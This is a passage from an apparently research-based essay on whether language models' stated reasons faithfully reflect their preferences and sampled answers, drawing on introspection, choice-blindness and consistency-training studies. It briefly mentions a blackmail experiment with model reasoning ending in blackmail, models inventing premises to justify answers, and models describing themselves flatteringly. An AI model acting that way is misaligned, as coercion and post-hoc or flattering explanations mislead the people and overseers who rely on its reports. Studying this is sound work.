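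$$D(\text{reasoning and answer}) = D(\text{reasoning}) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{answer}\mid\text{reasoning})\big]$$

In the table, the first term is zero and the second is 0.19 nats. With the four openings, the first is 0.31 nats and the second is zero, but only 0.18 of the first shows up in the answers. However, the total also includes harmless changes of wording, such as quoting the fare, unless we first group texts that mean the same thing.

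### What the measurements depend on

The way answers are grouped affects the result, because merging several answers into one category can lower a divergence but never raise it. If a line in the prompt moved recommendations from the night train to the day train, its effect would disappear for anyone who counted both as "train". Macar and colleagues treat two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median, so the same pair might count as similar or different depending on which other sentences are compared.

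The size of an effect also depends on temperature. If the travel model answers with a single token, the fare line moves the probabilities by 0.54 at a temperature of 0.5, by 0.30 at 1 and by 0.15 at 2, with divergences of 0.62, 0.18 and 0.05 nats. Temperature can also change which input has the larger effect. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the train has a probability of 0.6, which would rise to 0.95 without a warning about strikes and fall to 0.4 without the low fare. The warning then has the larger effect, 0.35 against 0.20. At a temperature of 0.25, the fare has the larger effect, 0.67 against 0.16.

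Results from real models also vary with temperature. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled several completions after each reasoning step, and compared the accuracy of chains whose uncertainty fell at every step with that of the rest. The difference was 23.1 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. Distribution-level explanations are still not arbitrary, since the policy includes its settings and we can measure effects at the temperature that the traveller used. But an explanation may stop being accurate when the operator changes the settings.

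Which runs enter the average can matter just as much. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edited arithmetic problems and checked whether a model's answer changed as it should. Let $A$ be 1 when it did, and $C$ be 1 when the model had answered the original problem correctly. Keeping only the correctly answered problems changes the measured rate by

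$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

For GLM-5.3, this was an increase of 7.4 percentage points. The blackmail experiment also selected chains of thought by outcome, using only those that ended in blackmail, so its result might not hold for all runs of the same prompt.

### The applicant who was turned down

The interview rate of 46 percent means that a model can give two identical applications different answers. The explanation "overqualification lowers the chance of an interview" is equally true of the applicant who was rejected and the one who got an interview. *Nudgeability* (2026) measured how much signals of confidence sway reasoning models. It similarly found that with sampled outputs, overall sensitivity was fairly stable, but the random seed affected which problems' answers flipped.

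For some complaints, the applicant should ask about the distribution of answers. If her name lowered her chance of an interview from 0.5 to 0.4, the process treated her unfairly, and she doesn't have to prove that she would have succeeded under another name. But this overall effect doesn't explain why she was rejected. Conditioning on the reasoning in her run comes closer to explaining that.

In the version of the travel model where reasoning affects the answer, the probability of "train" is 0.9 after a discussion of price, comfort or emissions and 0.23 after a discussion of speed. Reasoning about price therefore raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, while reasoning about speed lowered it to 0.23, so a run that discussed speed and still ended in "train" went against its reasoning. These statements describe particular runs, need no coupling, and differ between two runs with the same answer.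 *LIFT* (2025) uses a similar score, the drop in the log probability of the answer when a reasoning step and everything after it are removed.

Such statements need a suitable baseline. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut chains of thought on mathematics problems at successive points and looked for places where the model began to solve the problem in most continuations. These places look like breakthroughs, but every continuation had the same token limit, so some succeeded only because less work remained. When Bulut compared them with fresh attempts given the same total token budget, one breakthrough remained across 178 problem-model combinations. For the traveller, the baseline is the 0.7 from fresh runs.

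Bulut also shows why patterns across prompts may explain little about a single run. A predictor using the first four tokens separated successful from failed attempts fairly well across different problems, scoring 0.849 where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. It had apparently learned which problems were hard. Similarly, a pattern across many applicants may reflect their résumés without explaining why one of two identical applications failed.

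Conditioning can't explain the final draw. Of the runs that discuss price, one in ten ends in "plane", after the same kind of reasoning that leads to "train" in the other nine. Conditioning on more of the text, until the answer was almost certain, would only move the randomness to an earlier draw.

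## Do models report their preferences, or justify the answer they happened to give?

A model that has just recommended the plane will give a reason if the traveller asks for one, even when nothing explains the final draw. The reason might describe preferences that shape the model's recommendations in general, or the model might be making the best case for whichever answer it sampled.

A reason has preference-level faithfulness if the weights or orderings it cites match those that govern the policy's choices across many menus. Weights are easier to test. Suppose options A and B differ in several attributes, such as price and journey time, and let $d_i$ be A's value for attribute $i$ minus B's, as a fraction of the attribute's range. A logistic regression then fits weights $w_i$ to the policy's choices:

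$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i d_i}}$$

Each product $w_i d_i$ is the amount attribute $i$ adds to the log odds of choosing A. In the traveller's example, the fare line raises the log odds of the train from −0.41 to 0.85. If the fare line works through price, price adds about 1.25, and everything else together favours the plane by 0.41. The explanation "because it is cheaper" is faithful at this level if price also favours the cheaper option in other menus.

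A model could describe its preferences correctly by guessing, since nearly everyone likes low fares. Testers can rule out guessing by installing a preference that nobody would expect. They pick preference weights at random and fine-tune the model on choices that follow them, without stating the weights. They then check that the model's new choices follow the weights, and ask it to describe the weights in a separate conversation, where it can't look back at its choices.

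### Describing a preference that fine-tuning installed

Betley and co-authors used an early version of this design in 2025, fine-tuning models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) says the models could then report these tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at them. But "risk-seeking" is a broad label, and training on bold choices may also have taught the models to apply it to themselves.

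Plunkett and colleagues asked models to report their preferences as numbers instead. They invented 100 decision makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, then had the models make 50 new choices for each. Finally, they showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without letting them state a choice.

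Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. The table gives the main correlations from both studies.

| Model | Installed weights and actual choices | Actual choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B, after 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
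| Qwen3 32B, after 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Common sense can't explain the GPT-4o results. When the original models answered the same questions, their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' choices.

With a correlation of 0.54, if the true and reported weights both followed a bell curve centred on zero, the reported weight would have the right sign about 68 percent of the time. Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee the right sign. If the true weights were −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 and the model reported 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the two sets would correlate perfectly, but two negative preferences would be reported as positive.

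The Qwen3 results show that a model can follow a preference well before it can describe it. After 1,000 steps, the 32B model's choices were already close to the installed weights, but its descriptions were poor. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe the random preferences accurately. Two of them ended with negative correlations, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

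### Where does the report come from?

A report can be accurate without coming from the preference it describes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might have taught their models to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to give matching descriptions without introspection. Atkinson and colleagues call a report "grounded" if it arises from the process it describes, and they looked inside the network for signs of grounding.

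The researchers trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the 32B model. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same new character's preferences, but one built on the 1,000-step version of the model and the other on the 3,000-step version. All the models chose well, but only those built on the later version reported accurately. For each add-on, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity (1 would mean identical patterns) averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of the network's 64 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

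This is decent evidence that the accurate reports and the choices had a common source. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't establish this for an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but ungrounded. Such reports would still match the model's preferences, and so meet the definition of preference-level faithfulness, but there would be little reason to expect them to stay true if the preferences changed.

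Fine-tuning can also install exact choice probabilities. Buchanan and Foster chose two levels of risk aversion for Llama 3.1 8B and computed the logit gap that each level implied for every pair of portfolios. They then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its own gap and the target. The targets for $\beta$ were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and choices on new menus gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.004560. (Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors neither does. The misses are too small to matter in practice.)

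In the earlier choice between portfolios returning 12 and 8 percent, the fitted values imply that the first model takes the riskier one 98 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. Buchanan and Foster did not ask either model to describe its attitude to risk, so we don't know whether the second would call itself more cautious. Asking would be a useful test for a stochastic policy, since Plunkett and colleagues ran all their queries at a temperature of 0.

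### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

The evidence is weaker for preferences that nobody deliberately installed. Plunkett and colleagues also tested characters that the models had never seen in fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models' reported weights correlated with their actual choices at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. But the reports and the choices could both come from the same common sense about what such a person would want. Atkinson and colleagues offer this explanation for a similar result in Qwen3 models before any fine-tuning.

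Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 model configurations behaved on nine evaluations, one of which recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates under different conditions. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.28, when the same questions asked about "capable AI agents in general", and it was 0.35 for the average of what other models predicted about themselves.

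The one difference was that, where a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, the models gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So a model that explains its behaviour by its values may be giving a flattering description of a typical AI assistant. The models gave rates of behaviour, not attribute weights, so the study doesn't contradict the findings on installed preferences, but it suggests that we shouldn't extend those findings to everything a model says about itself.

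Training can make models follow constraints more often while making them worse at reporting those constraints. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, a 2026 study of models that learned to avoid certain ingredients, fine-tuning raised compliance from 4 to 90 percent, but the score for reporting the constraints on request fell from an already low 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Broad changes may be easier to report. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after training had made them so, and less harmful after further training had partly or wholly undone the change.

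### Reasons for choices nobody made

People sometimes explain a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 percent of these 354 trials, and in no more than 26 percent when later reports were counted. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

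The reasons people gave for swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for photographs they had chosen. Some people cited features found only in the face they had rejected. Others still described their original choice, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so their explanations sometimes kept part of the original reason. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a later study that measured pupils, also reports evidence that people can detect a swap without saying so.

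A false reason for one choice can still cite a real preference. Someone who says she chose a photograph for the dark hair may usually prefer dark hair, even if the woman she chose was blonde. This may be part of why choice blindness can coexist with fairly good self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study, between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted their choices. But the tasks also differ, and it is probably easier to say how much price matters than what makes a face attractive.

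In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a version of the swap on people and language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, as annotators do to produce data for reward training, and did not report 91 percent of 200 swaps. Fifteen language models did the same task and gave reasons for their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger.

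Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in between 4.1 and 33.0 percent. The models did much better than people, but they still had their original answers and reasons in context. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Three other models also became significantly worse, while six still rejected nearly all the false statements. Models were also more likely to accept a false choice when their original preference was weak, which is when sampling is most likely to produce different answers.

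There is some evidence that models defend an answer because it is theirs. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. In that case, the original model changed its mind 33.2 percent of the time when it could see the answer and 31.3 percent when it couldn't.

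### Did the model mean to say that?

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how models decide whether an output is their own. He gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked the models whether they had meant to say it, they usually called it an accident.

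He then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activity representing the forced word to the model's activations while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up an explanation for it. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have this effect, nor did adding the right pattern after the forced answer. The model therefore seems to have compared the word with something it had computed earlier, rather than only judging afterwards whether the word fitted the sentence.

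This result suggests that a model can have some access to what it was about to say, which it would need to report its reasons for a sampled answer accurately. But the model invented its explanation for the forced word, even though its claim to have "intended" the word had a real internal cause. In Lederman and Mahowald (2026), *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, large open models also detected interference with their activations, but often couldn't identify the added concept and guessed common words such as "apple".

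The test would probably not help a model recognise an ordinary unlucky draw. "Bread" stands out because the model would almost never have said it. If the travel model gives the plane a probability of 0.3, it would often choose the plane, so it would have little reason to treat that answer as a mistake.

A model that writes out its reasoning first may still be justifying an answer it had already settled on. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that researchers could often predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model had written any reasoning. When they steered the activations towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented premises in its reasoning to support that answer.

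### When two runs give opposite answers

There is little direct evidence on whether a model's reasons for opposite answers fit a single set of preferences. Such reasons can be compatible. Suppose one run of the travel model recommends the train "because it is cheaper" and another recommends the plane "because it is faster". A policy that always weighs both price and speed could truthfully give either reason, because the train is always cheaper and the plane is always faster.

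The reasons do conflict if price is said to matter more than speed in the first run and less in the second. If the model weighs price and speed the same way in every run, at least one of these claims is false. If the weighting changes from run to run, both could be true, though the choice probabilities may not be enough to establish this. The reasons also conflict if the same attribute is given as a reason for an option in one run and against it in the other. For example, a model might describe the train's long journey as relaxing when it recommends the train and as exhausting when it recommends the plane.

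The closest real example comes from Wu's pilot experiment. DeepSeek-V3 said it preferred response B because it steered the conversation towards practical steps, and criticised response A as vague and repetitive. When Wu then told the model that it had preferred A, it replied that A was clear and focused, while B introduced a confusing tangent. No fixed weights could make both explanations right. But this happened in only one of 100 cases, and the model may have been deferring to the experimenter. It would have no need to defer in two independent runs.

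A proper test would sample the same question many times and compare the explanations with weights fitted to choices from other menus. What the explanations say about the rejected option is more revealing than the advantages they list for the chosen one, since an honest model and one that merely justifies its answer would both list those. If a model that reports its preferences recommends the plane, its explanation should still say that the low fare counted in the train's favor. On the figures above, it should also say that the case for the train was stronger overall.

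### Preferences that predict choices but don't motivate

Even an accurate report of the preferences behind a model's choices may explain little of its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as policy proposals or saving the lives of people from different countries. They then fitted a utility to each outcome with a Thurstonian model. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and type of outcome.

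Zhou and Ackerman then used the same outcomes as rewards. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if the model's entry won. A panel of three language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | Clear effects, out of 28 model and task combinations |
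|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% | 0 |
| An added appeal to work hard, against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The second row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could tell. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5 percent of the time against one with no sponsor, so the models were not ignoring the sponsor's promise altogether, as they might have if it was obviously made up. The result might still depend on the type of task. Someone can sincerely prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it, especially if she always tries her best.

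A fitted utility supports claims about choices like the ones used to fit it. If a model picks one policy over another and says that it values the first more, the utility's high accuracy on new choices supports that statement, but it wouldn't support the model's claim that it worked hard on an essay because it cares about the policy. Similarly, a preference that reliably predicts the travel model's answer to "train or plane?" might not affect its advice in a long conversation.

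### Would training for consistency make reports true?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose to train models on how their answers relate to one another as well as on each answer separately. In the simplest case, a function $\phi$ scores how consistent two answers are, and training tries to raise its average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p(\cdot\mid x_1),\; y_2\sim p(\cdot\mid x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]$$

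The two prompts might ask the same question in different words, or one might ask the model to describe its behaviour while the other tests that behaviour. In the second case, training can remove a mismatch by changing the description to fit the behaviour or by changing the behaviour to fit the description. Suppose the travel model says that the order of the options doesn't affect its choice, but it actually favours the first. The first kind of training would teach it to report that it favours the first option. The second would remove the effect of order, which the traveller might prefer, but the model's earlier explanations would still be false.

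Comparing answers only with each other is riskier. If $\phi$ is 1 when two runs agree and 0 when they don't, a policy that recommends the train with probability $p$ has an average score of $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is 0.58 when $p=0.7$ and reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always recommends the train or always the plane. Training would therefore remove the randomness instead of teaching the model to explain it. If we applied the same score to the reasons, the model could get a perfect score by saying "because it is cheaper" every time, whatever had influenced the answer.

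Pres and colleagues recognise several of these dangers. They warn that a model could score well on consistency by becoming too cautious to contradict itself, and they cite work in which consistency training increased sycophancy. They also say that consistency between behaviour and explanation alone does not guarantee honesty, and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness.

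One of their examples avoids the problem with randomness. To train a model to state its confidence, they compare the stated probability with how often the model answers correctly over many samples. The travel model could similarly learn to say that it would recommend the train about 70 percent of the time, without having to make the same recommendation every time. To train it to report its preferences, one could compare the weights it reports with weights fitted to many of its choices.

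Plunkett and colleagues have tried something close to this. They fine-tuned their models to report the installed weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The installed weights differed slightly from those that the models' choices revealed. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. Uniform reports can't explain the rise, because each new character had its own random weights, and a standard answer would have matched them no better than chance.

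It is less clear that this would work outside such a controlled setting. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models could learn to predict that behaviour, but the gains didn't transfer broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it. Anyone who trains a model to report its preferences would have to measure its choices again afterwards.
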